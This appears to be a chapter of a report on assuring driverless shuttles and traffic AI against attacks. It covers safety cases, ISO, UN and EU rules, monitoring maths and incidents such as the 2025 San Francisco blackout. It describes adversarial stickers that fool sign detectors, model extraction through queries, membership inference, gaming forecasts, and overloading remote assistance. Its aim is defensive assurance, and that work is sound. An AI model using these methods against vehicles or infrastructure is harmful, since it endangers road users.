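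Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes one way to connect safety and security work. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in the United States, measures its security design through its safety case. It has also built intrusion detection into the software that handles faults, so a detected attack can make a truck pull over. Safety and security teams can still write separate arguments, provided they agree when to tell each other about accepted risks, assumptions and planned patches.

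### Defeaters and independent review

A defeater is a stated reason why the argument may be wrong. In GSN, a reviewer draws a dashed arrow from the challenge to the part it attacks, and puts a cross over that part if the challenge succeeds. Reviewers can challenge any element or link in the diagram:

- The claim: an altered sign fooled a shuttle on 8 of 20 passes.
- The evidence: the testers' search was still finding better patterns when they stopped.
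- The link: single passes of 60 signs don't show how the most effective one performs.
- An assumption: a dealer has sold a damaged shuttle with its computer inside.

The developer can answer a defeater by adding evidence, changing the system or narrowing the claim, and reviewers can challenge that answer. If the developer replies that the buyer of the damaged shuttle promised to destroy its computer, a reviewer can point out that nobody has checked, and the defeater stays open. A defeater should remain in the case even after it is answered, because a later change to the system may make it apply again.

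Reviewers need enough independence to find defeaters the developer would prefer not to hear about. They should receive the raw results, including those of abandoned tests, and a budget to run their own attacks. It also helps if they write down what each result supports before reading the claim it is meant to support.

An audit of the process is easier to arrange but provides less assurance. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited how Waymo manages its safety case. The auditors examined policies on creating claims and identifying evidence, and interviewed staff to check that Waymo applied those policies consistently. They confirmed that the programme followed an industry best practice and the international standard ISO 15026-2. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo handles its claims in an orderly way, but a company could follow a good process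 and still overlook an attack.

Internal review can complement outside review. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) describes a safety review board of senior managers who oversee cybersecurity as well as driving. Employees can also raise safety concerns anonymously through a "Red Button" programme, which gives engineers a way to report a weakness without openly challenging their manager.

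### Residual risk and refusing release

Some defeaters will still be open when the city has to decide. For each one, the case should record what could happen, how often, who accepted the risk, when the acceptance expires and what would cancel it earlier. The person who accepts a risk should have the authority to stop the service and should not be responsible for launching it on time.

The results justify refusing to release the shuttles. Stickers designed using the shuttles' own model raise the miss rate to 30%, and the city can't show that the model will stay secret.

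The developer could respond by making the shuttles brake at every stop line on the map, whatever the cameras detect. The city would then replace the claim about detecting signs with one about crossing stop lines, and support it with closed-loop tests. To cover temporary signs, it could close a road to shuttles until staff have entered the new signs on the map. If it can't do that reliably, it should keep refusing.

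The city should set its release rule before it knows the results. One reasonable rule is that no service starts while a defeater is open against any claim whose failure could kill someone. Aurora was stricter with its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, and would not launch until the whole safety case was closed. The case was 97% closed at the end of October 2024, and Aurora launched the route in April 2025. Aurora says it validated the decision to launch through its safety case framework.

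A percentage is a poor basis for a release decision because it treats all claims alike. Aurora says its case for driverless trucks operated by its customers has about 550 claims, each assigned to a team that has to produce the evidence. Three percent of those would be about 16 claims, any of which might concern the brakes.

### What published cases say about attacks

Companies mostly publish summaries and methods rather than complete assurance cases with their evidence. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out Waymo's method for showing that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The 2025 announcement about the audit of Waymo's safety case does not mention attacks.

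Aurora's 2025 report covers security in more detail, with a cybersecurity chapter on signed software, trusted start-up, restricted access and protected communication with remote staff. Aurora also conducts a threat analysis of the whole system and commissions periodic outside assessments. These measures prevent people from changing the software or sending false commands, but they would not stop someone from fooling a vehicle with a sticker on a road sign.

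Aurora's chapters on cybersecurity and foreseeable misuse do not mention inputs designed to fool a model. Aurora divides misuse into usability errors, such as mistakes by tired staff, and errors in the system's design. Neither category naturally covers a stranger who deliberately alters a sign. However, Aurora says it treats every functional area as a potential target, so its unpublished threat analysis may cover such attacks. An assurer who depends on a supplier's case should ask for a description of the attacker, the method used to search for attack patterns, and the results for the most effective pattern.

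### Confirmation bias and unknown attacks

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, and a format based on supporting a claim encourages them to look for favourable evidence. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft, criticised safety cases for bias. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) refers to this criticism when it introduces the notation for challenges. The Club also recommends that authors and reviewers examine every case critically to remove bias.

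Reviewers can record objections in the notation, but the notation doesn't ensure that they look for any. An author can also fill a diagram with defeaters that are easy to answer. Strong evidence that defeaters reduce bias would require comparing reviews done with and without them.

Support for AMLAS comes mainly from case studies. Besides the work on the AI Clinician, Borg and colleagues applied it to a pedestrian emergency braking system, and Hawkins and colleagues to a satellite-based wildfire alert. These studies show that teams can complete the process and that it helps them connect a model's targets to real hazards. Each covers only one system, so they can't show that AMLAS leads to better release decisions than another method would. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how effective it is.

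The city can estimate how thorough its review is by having two reviewers work separately and comparing what they find. For example, if one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 8 in common, the second has found two thirds of the flaws the first found. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all the flaws, there are about 10 ÷ (2/3) = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are obvious and others are hard for anyone to spot, so the city can use it to prove that a review is inadequate but not that it is complete. The city could also plant a few known errors, such as a result from only three runs presented as proof, and count how many the reviewers catch.

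A second criticism is that no evidence covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. This is true, and more testing doesn't solve it. The best reply is that the top claim of a sound case covers only the system's resistance to a described attacker. Some protections, such as braking at every mapped stop line or driving more slowly, also work when nobody has predicted the attack.

No assurance case can give a council the probability that a new attack will injure someone next year, but the city can limit how long it relies on an outdated argument. The top claim expires after 12 months, and the case should list the events that would end it sooner, such as a newly published attack that works on a similar detector.

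## Meeting the standards and laws that apply

A sound assurance case may convince the city that its shuttles are acceptable, but the manufacturer still needs legal approval before they can carry passengers. An authority can grant that approval even if nobody has searched for the sticker pattern that fools the shuttles best.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or approval authority relies on them. UN vehicle regulations bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them, and EU regulations apply directly in every member state. The examples below assume the invented city is in the EU.

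### Five standards for road vehicles

| Document | What the developer has to show | Attackers in its scope |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a software bug, don't create unreasonable risk | No, though safety staff must communicate with cybersecurity staff |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | The vehicle is safe when nothing is broken, despite limits such as a camera dazzled by low sun | No, it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse |
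| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | The company finds and treats cybersecurity risks throughout the vehicle's life | Yes, in general terms |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors in the output of AI components don't make the vehicle behave unsafely | Not named |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | A complete automated driving system is safe, through its design, verification and validation | Cybersecurity where it affects safety |

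The last two are specifications, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing. None of the five documents mentions adversarial inputs, model extraction or membership inference in its scope. ISO/SAE 21434 can cover all three, because its threat analysis allows for any threat and includes harm to privacy, but the analyst has to think of each attack.

Dividing the work between two standards can leave a gap. ISO 21448 applies if evenly spaced fence posts confuse a shuttle's stereo camera, but ISO/SAE 21434 applies if somebody projects the same stripes onto a van. The weakness is identical and one repair may fix both, but if a company has a separate team for each standard, each team may assume the other is testing for it.

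### UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the process by which an authority approves a vehicle design before sale. EU law has required compliance for all new cars and buses since July 2024. The consolidated text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), sets out two stages. The manufacturer first obtains a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. For each vehicle type, it then carries out a risk assessment, protects the vehicle against the risks it finds, and tests whether the protection works. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle. The manufacturer must also report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

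The authority tests only a sample of the protections, focusing on risks that the manufacturer rated as high. A manufacturer that uses one of the coarser rating methods in ISO/SAE 21434 could rate an evasion attack such as an altered stop sign as a minor risk, and the authority might then never test it. The city should ask the shuttles' manufacturer whether its assessment included altered signs and how it rated them.

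The regulation may not cover altered signs. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any component of the vehicle. An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including interference with sensors, but this fits a light aimed at a camera better than a sticker. The best argument for including stickers is that the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk".

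The same annex treats the other attacks unevenly:

- It lists the extraction of proprietary software from a vehicle. This covers someone who reads the detector out of a scrapped shuttle, but not someone who copies the journey planner by querying it.
- It lists unauthorised access to the owner's private information, including location. A shuttle's owner is the operator, so the wording does not clearly protect passengers. Membership inference may also need no unauthorised access, because the attacker can use answers that the system gives to anyone.
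- It lists falsified driving data and the Sybil attack, in which one attacker pretends to be many vehicles. These resemble gamification, but the regulation protects vehicles, not a planner that receives false complaints.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must track software versions, protect updates from tampering, and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. A retrained detector is an update, so the manufacturer must assess it, but the regulation does not specifically require a new search for stickers that fool the detector.

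### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) explains that there are two texts with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect only once a country adopts it into national law, and it also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

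Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. No vehicle can have approval under it before it takes effect.

The regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with pass marks, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft global regulation emphasises the safety case over any single measure of performance. A developer who has built a good assurance case has therefore already done much of the work needed to comply. The rules leave cybersecurity largely to Regulations No. 155 and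 156.

Authorities may find it hard to check compliance consistently. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper that, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement.

The shuttles need approval under the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. These rules combine performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

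### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the tests the city has been running. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Under the full wording, reproduced by DATUREX, they must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data and models, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The Act's preamble also gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model, though a preamble guides interpretation without creating duties.

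The article sets no numerical limit on attack success but requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes natural changes in a model's input, such as a shift in the kind of data it receives, from adversarial ones. The Act covers the first mainly under robustness and the second under cybersecurity. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but does not mention cybersecurity there, so official benchmarks for the attacks may take longer to appear.

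Article 15 does not apply directly to the shuttles. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by vehicle type-approval law, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this. Another article, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. The manufacturer will have to comply only once the vehicle rules include such requirements, which is expected "in due course" under the amending regulation, with no date given.

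The Act classes safety components in road traffic management as high-risk because their failure could endanger people on a large scale. The rules for a traffic management model therefore depend largely on whether it is a safety component. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and Junklewitz (2025) also stress the concept's importance for vehicles, in a study based on a workshop with 21 academics. The European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. Systems that only improve efficiency or convenience have no safety function.

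The part of the preamble reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55* describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect people or infrastructure but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. A model that keeps the lights red while a slow pedestrian is still crossing would probably qualify. The journey planner almost certainly would not, and a model that divides green time to shorten queues probably would not either, provided that separate equipment prevents conflicting green lights.

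The Commission published draft guidelines on these questions on 19 May 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes them as setting a narrow gateway, because a system must meet several conditions at once. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form. The draft was published before the new definition was adopted, so an assurer should check any classification based on the draft against the amended Act.

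The amending regulation also postponed the high-risk requirements:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including safety components in road traffic and electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the listed product laws, where the Act applies in full | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) also lists 2 August 2030 as a new deadline for high-risk systems used by public authorities. The original Act already set that date for systems that public authorities were using before the rules applied. A traffic system that a city buys in 2028 may therefore not have until 2030 to comply.

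Older systems are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. If a supplier sells even one unit of a pedestrian detector before December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements. Retraining the detector to resist sticker attacks might count as a significant change, which would give the supplier a reason not to fix a known weakness.

Data protection law applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and it is the main legal protection against inference attacks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the planner's trip records, and also the hospital forecasts if someone could identify patients from them. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board named membership inference among the attacks that developers should test for before calling a model anonymous.

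### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and there is no federal type approval for automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for comments on the draft global regulation in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, partly to decide how the regulation might relate to future US action. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until July 2027. A summary from GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters for the guidance, including safety cases, roadworks and emergency responders, but none on cybersecurity.

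However, NHTSA's separate 2022 guidance on vehicle cybersecurity, which is voluntary, covers evasion more explicitly than the UN rules. It advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras, false lidar and radar signals, and inputs that trigger false detections in machine-learning models.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full authorisation scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help remove obstacles to deployment in the UK.

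China regulates in more detail. Its mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and includes test methods as well as management requirements. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that its regulation on automated driving builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions, according to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs.

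### Rail, aviation and electricity

The method used for the shuttles also works in other sectors, but the legal position and the numbers change.

For rail, the main EU document is Directive 2016/797 on interoperability, which the AI Act treats like vehicle type approval. The Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes the technical rules, but Article 15 does not bind the train's manufacturer directly. In practice, rail differs from road most in braking distance. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 metres to stop, compared with 21 metres for a shuttle. Testers of an obstacle detector would therefore have to check whether a pattern hides an object more than 550 metres away, where it covers only a few pixels.

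Aviation has a similar legal arrangement. When the European Commission makes certain rules under EU aviation law, it must take the AI requirements into account without interfering with existing certification. The European Union extended this arrangement to more of those rules in July 2026. Aviation tolerates far lower failure rates, though, and regulators conventionally expect a large aeroplane to have fewer than one of the most catastrophic failures per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or 1,000 years of flying by 1,000 aircraft at 3,000 hours a year each. A developer therefore can't rely on testing alone and needs independent systems that prevent a fooled model from causing a crash.

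The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk, alongside those in road traffic, so Article 15 will apply to them directly from December 2027. A model that disconnects a line to prevent a fire would probably count as a safety component, but one that only forecasts demand to save money probably would not.

Gamification is a concern in electricity networks because some customers earn money by using less than a forecast. Suppose a household normally uses 2 kWh in the evening peak. If it deliberately uses 5 kWh for several evenings, the forecasting model will predict 5 kWh, and the household can then be paid for "saving" 3 kWh by returning to normal. Ten thousand such households would leave the network operator 30 MWh short of the saving it had counted on. Checking the meters would not reveal the problem, because every reading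 would be accurate.

### How the four attacks are covered

In the table below, "explicit" means that a document names the attack or a clear example of it. "Implied" means that a broader duty should cover the attack. The ratings for the ISO documents are based on the documents' scopes.

| Requirement | Evasion | Extraction | Inference | Gamification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
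| ISO 21448 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied, for vehicles |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Implied | Explicit for software taken from a vehicle | Implied | Explicit for false vehicle data, absent for travellers' reports |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
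| UN Regulation No. 185 (not in force) | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Explicit | Implied | Implied, and explicit in the preamble | Implied for outsiders, absent for authorised users |
| GDPR | Absent | Absent | Implied | Absent |

By a simple count, the ten documents cover gamification no less than extraction, even though gamification is the newest of the four terms and needs no technical skill. Each is absent from seven documents. For vehicles, gamification is covered better than evasion, because Regulation No. 155 names fake vehicles and falsified driving data but never mentions an altered road sign.

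For journey planners, it is right. Of the ten documents, only the GDPR clearly applies to the city's planner, and it protects travellers' data, not their chance of a seat. Even if the planner were high-risk, Article 15 of the AI Act would fit badly, because it concerns unauthorised third parties, and a resident who files a false complaint through their own account is an authorised user. The city will therefore have to write its own requirement, for example by putting its limit on honest travellers' extra waiting time in the supplier's contract.

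### Fixed tests or good processes

Regulators disagree about whether to prescribe tests for AI in vehicles or to examine how manufacturers develop it. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" to the UN group on AI, according to a summary from GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would check how a company handles data, development, testing, changes and monitoring. They would not need test procedures for particular AI products, and manufacturers would not need new approval for each model update.

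The strongest argument for this approach is that attacks change faster than regulations. If a regulator had required cars to withstand the three published sticker attacks that Wang, Xie and colleagues tried, three of the four cars they tested would have passed. Newer attacks such as the DiffSign posters might still fool those cars. A manufacturer can also train its detector on the prescribed patterns so that it passes the test without becoming much harder to fool.

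A process audit, however, depends on auditors who can recognise a weak test. The UK and Germany proposed the UN group on AI in a 2025 paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, which stated that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. Regulation No. 155 lists ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and an early version of ISO 21448 as examples of standards an authority's staff should know, but it lists no AI standard. An auditor with that background might accept a report that three old attacks failed without asking whether the testers had searched for a stronger one.

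Several governments want to keep the option of more specific rules. The EU's representative insisted that the group's guidance should not rule out later requirements, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has proposed discussing requirements for end-to-end systems, in which one model performs the whole driving task, because their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce. For now, the group is drafting a document on emerging practices, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the new driving rules as a beginning, not as proof that the technology works.

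A regulator could avoid much of the problem by requiring testers to search for effective patterns instead of prescribing a pattern. The rule might require independent testers with full access to the model, a minimum search effort, and a report on the most effective pattern at the distances where the vehicle has to act. It could also set a limit on failures, such as the city's 5% of passes. Manufacturers couldn't prepare for particular stickers, and authorities could compare results across vehicles.

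The minimum effort would need regular updates as attacks improve, and the UN system can make them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* (2023) records that all 35 countries that voted in 2023 supported clearer examples of false messages in the regulation, and that the change took effect in January 2024. The same process could add altered road signs to the list of threats every manufacturer must consider.

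## Watching for attacks in operation and responding to them

The city's assurance case depends on assumptions that can become false while the shuttles are running. For example, it assumes that people alter no more than ten stop signs a year, that a crew restores each one within a day, and that no attacker controls more than 100 accounts. After release, the city has to keep checking these assumptions and look for attacks that the case does not cover.

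### Telling an attack from an ordinary error

When a shuttle misses a sign, engineers need enough information to work out why. The log should contain the camera frames from the whole approach, the other sensors' readings, the detector's scores, the sign's map entry, the software version and the shuttle's movements. If the log records only the miss, engineers can't tell whether it was caused by stickers on the sign or by low sun.

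Engineers can replay the frames with the stickers digitally covered. If the detector then finds the sign, the stickers probably caused the miss. They can then replace the stickers with plain ones of the same size. If the detector still finds the sign, the printed pattern matters, and somebody may have designed it to fool the detector. The replay can't prove intent, because a band's sticker could have the same effect by accident.

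The places and times of the alarms often reveal more than a single frame:

| Where alarms concentrate | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| One sign, many shuttles | An altered, dirty or overgrown sign | Send a crew |
| One shuttle, many signs | A dirty camera, or a film stuck over it | Inspect the sensors |
| The whole fleet, just after an update | Faulty software | Return to the previous version |
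| One district, all at once | Weather, a power cut or a coordinated attack | Ask the utility and the police |
| Places with no mapped sign, moving with traffic | A false sign on a vehicle | Review the video |

The other attacks leave different traces, and some leave none:

| Attack | What the operator can watch for | What its logs would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Accounts that request many journeys and book none | Measurements on a scrapped shuttle's chip |
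| Inference | Repeated requests about one person's home or clinic | Analysis of figures the city has published |
| Gamification | Clusters of complaints that trip records contradict | False claims about feelings |

If travellers book one in ten of the journeys they look up, and the requests are independent, the chance that 100 requests lead to no booking is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. An account with that record is worth investigating. Someone trying to copy the system can avoid detection by booking some journeys, but this costs money.

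### Why most alarms are false

Consider a larger operator, with about 1,800 shuttles and one million sign encounters a day. Its monitor raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal encounters, and catches nine of the ten encounters that somebody has attacked that day:

False alarms: 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

Share of alarms that are real: 9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, even though the monitor catches 90% of attacks. At two minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 33 hours a day checking alarms to find nine attacked encounters. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0009%, about 110 times lower. Few monitors could achieve that without missing many more attacks.

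Combining reports is more practical. Suppose the million encounters are 200 passes of each of 5,000 signs, and the ten attacked encounters all involve the same sign. If false alarms are independent, the chance of exactly k of them at one sign in a day is

P(k) = C(200, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(200 − k)

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k passes out of 200. Adding up these probabilities shows how many unaltered signs the operator would flag by chance:

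| Alarms required at one sign in a day | Unaltered signs flagged per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 907 |
| 2 | 87 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.01, or about one every three months |

The attacked sign still exceeds a threshold of five, because it has nine alarms. A shuttle passes it about every seven minutes, so the operator would know within about 40 minutes. If people altered ten signs a year and the operator detected them all, about ten of every 14 alerts would be real.

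In practice, false alarms are not independent, because a branch in front of a sign can trigger an alarm on every pass, just as a sticker can. The operator should compare each sign with its history, since leaves usually grow over weeks while a sticker appears overnight. It should also require alarms from several shuttles, so that one dirty camera can't trigger an alert by itself.

Quiet roads need a different rule, because a sign that shuttles pass four times a day can't produce five alarms in a day. Two alarms in a row would happen by chance only once in a million pairs of passes, so an alert triggered by two in a row would be false about once every 250 days across 1,000 such signs.

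Combining reports doesn't help if the monitor misses the same altered sign every time. A monitor with a 90% detection rate may miss one in ten designs every time while always detecting the rest.

### Responding across the fleet

The response should grow with the evidence. After one alarm at a mapped sign, the next shuttles stop there regardless of what their cameras detect. When the alarms reach the threshold, the operator sends a crew, keeps the sign as evidence and searches recent video for the same pattern elsewhere. If it finds the pattern at several junctions, it can lower the speed limit for the whole fleet or close some routes.

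For a planner, the equivalent is to pause retraining and return to a version from before the false reports.

The law also requires the operator to report the incident to the authorities, and the operator should do so before it knows the cause. The first report can give the time, place, software version and number of vehicles, and a later one can add the explanation. The operator should share the attack pattern only with those who need it, because publishing it would help people copy the attack.

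A central update can reach a driverless fleet very quickly. In May 2026, Waymo recalled software that might slow a vehicle for a flooded lane without stopping it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), every affected vehicle had already received an interim remedy. A bad update sent the same way could reach every vehicle just as quickly.

### When a whole fleet needs help

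On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The blackout showed how a cautious rule can stop many vehicles at once, even though nobody had attacked Waymo's robotaxis.

Waymo (2026) described the event in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

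Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it doesn't measure how many cars the dark signals stopped. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

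SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That can't be right if only 829 were in the area, and the figure probably counts each stop as a separate vehicle. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with the filing. SFCTA also reports more serious harm than Waymo does. It says at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In its filing, Waymo said it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, but that it could not speak for their experience.

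Remote assistance can work for hours and then fail quickly once requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. They keep up with 35 requests a minute, but at 50 the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined at a hearing in March 2026 to disclose how many remote operators it has for its fleet.

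Other shared resources can fail at the same time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, which vehicles need to reach remote staff. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff treat every car separately.

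Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a blackout area so that its cars send fewer requests. These changes address this kind of blackout, but an attacker could overload remote support in other ways, such as by triggering many false obstacle alarms. If all 50 of the city's shuttles requested help at once and two operators needed five minutes for each, the last shuttle would wait over two hours. The city should rehearse that case, including what the shuttles do when they can't reach an operator.

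An outage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 may have had a similar cause, but the evidence is weaker. Vehicles from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected. A commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stops to a lost connection with the cloud. It adds that a Chinese safety standard, then awaiting approval, would require vehicles to cope by themselves when remote help fails. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that part of the service had returned but that Baidu had still not published the cause.

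The Next Web (2026) calls this kind of event "correlated failure". A signalling fault can similarly stop every train on a line, so its claim that conventional transport has no equivalent is too strong. Human-driven taxis do differ, because their drivers don't all depend on the same office for answers.

### Retesting after each update

Any change to the software can weaken a defence that worked before, so the city needs to decide in advance which tests each update triggers:

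| Update | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Detector | Replay recorded passes, try all earlier patterns, then search for new ones |
| Route map | Drive the changed junctions, with and without altered signs |
| Retrained planner | Submit a fixed set of false reports, and repeat the membership inference test |
| Monitor | Measure false alarms and check that it still catches known attacks |
| Remote support | Simulate every shuttle asking for help at once |

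The earlier patterns are not enough on their own, because testers designed them against older models.

The city can also install an update on five shuttles first, which reveals gross faults and keeps most of the fleet running if the update fails. But five shuttles would need about 110 days to complete the 300,000 encounters needed to support a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, so replayed recordings have to provide most of the early evidence.

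Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows why the city must keep watching after a fix. In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 driving systems that could enter a closed construction zone and keep driving. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the recall record, states that Waymo began installing new software on 16 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) then reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or injury.

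Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November, and that the company then stopped using freeways in all its markets. A second recall later that month covered 4,488 vehicles. The later incidents may have had a different cause, so they don't prove that the June update failed. The second recall also included a newer generation of the driving system.

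A quiet period after a fix can easily mislead. If a fault used to cause two incidents a month at random, a useless fix would still have a 14% chance (e^−2) of being followed by a month without incidents. The operator needs six weeks without incidents to reduce that chance to 5%. Only time when the vehicles face the dangerous situation counts, so a month without freeway driving doesn't show whether the fix works on freeways.

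### What is known about real attacks

Public evidence about attacks on transport mixes several things that an assurer should keep apart:

| Evidence | Examples | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' demonstrations | Stickers that hid a stop sign from a production car | The attack can work in the tested conditions |
| Ordinary computer intrusions | Electronic car theft; the ransomware that disrupted airport check-in across Europe in September 2025 | Criminals attack transport software without having to fool a model |
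| Manipulation of services in use | False bookings, invented traffic jams, cones around robotaxis in Denver | People exploit a system's decision rules with simple tools |
| Defects and outages | The San Francisco blackout, Waymo's recalls | Systems can fail badly without an attacker |

André Weimerskirch assessed in 2026 that confirmed vehicle security incidents remain largely limited to theft and chip tuning. Confirmed evasion attacks on public roads therefore appear to be rare or nonexistent, and the clearest real cases are of gaming.

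MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems, includes case studies of both real incidents and researchers' exercises, so a listing there doesn't prove that criminals have used a technique. Incident databases depend on what people report. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu lists the Wuhan outage as a reported system failure, based on three reports. OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) has a summary marked as AI-generated. Neither entry can establish the cause of the outage, which Baidu hasn't published.

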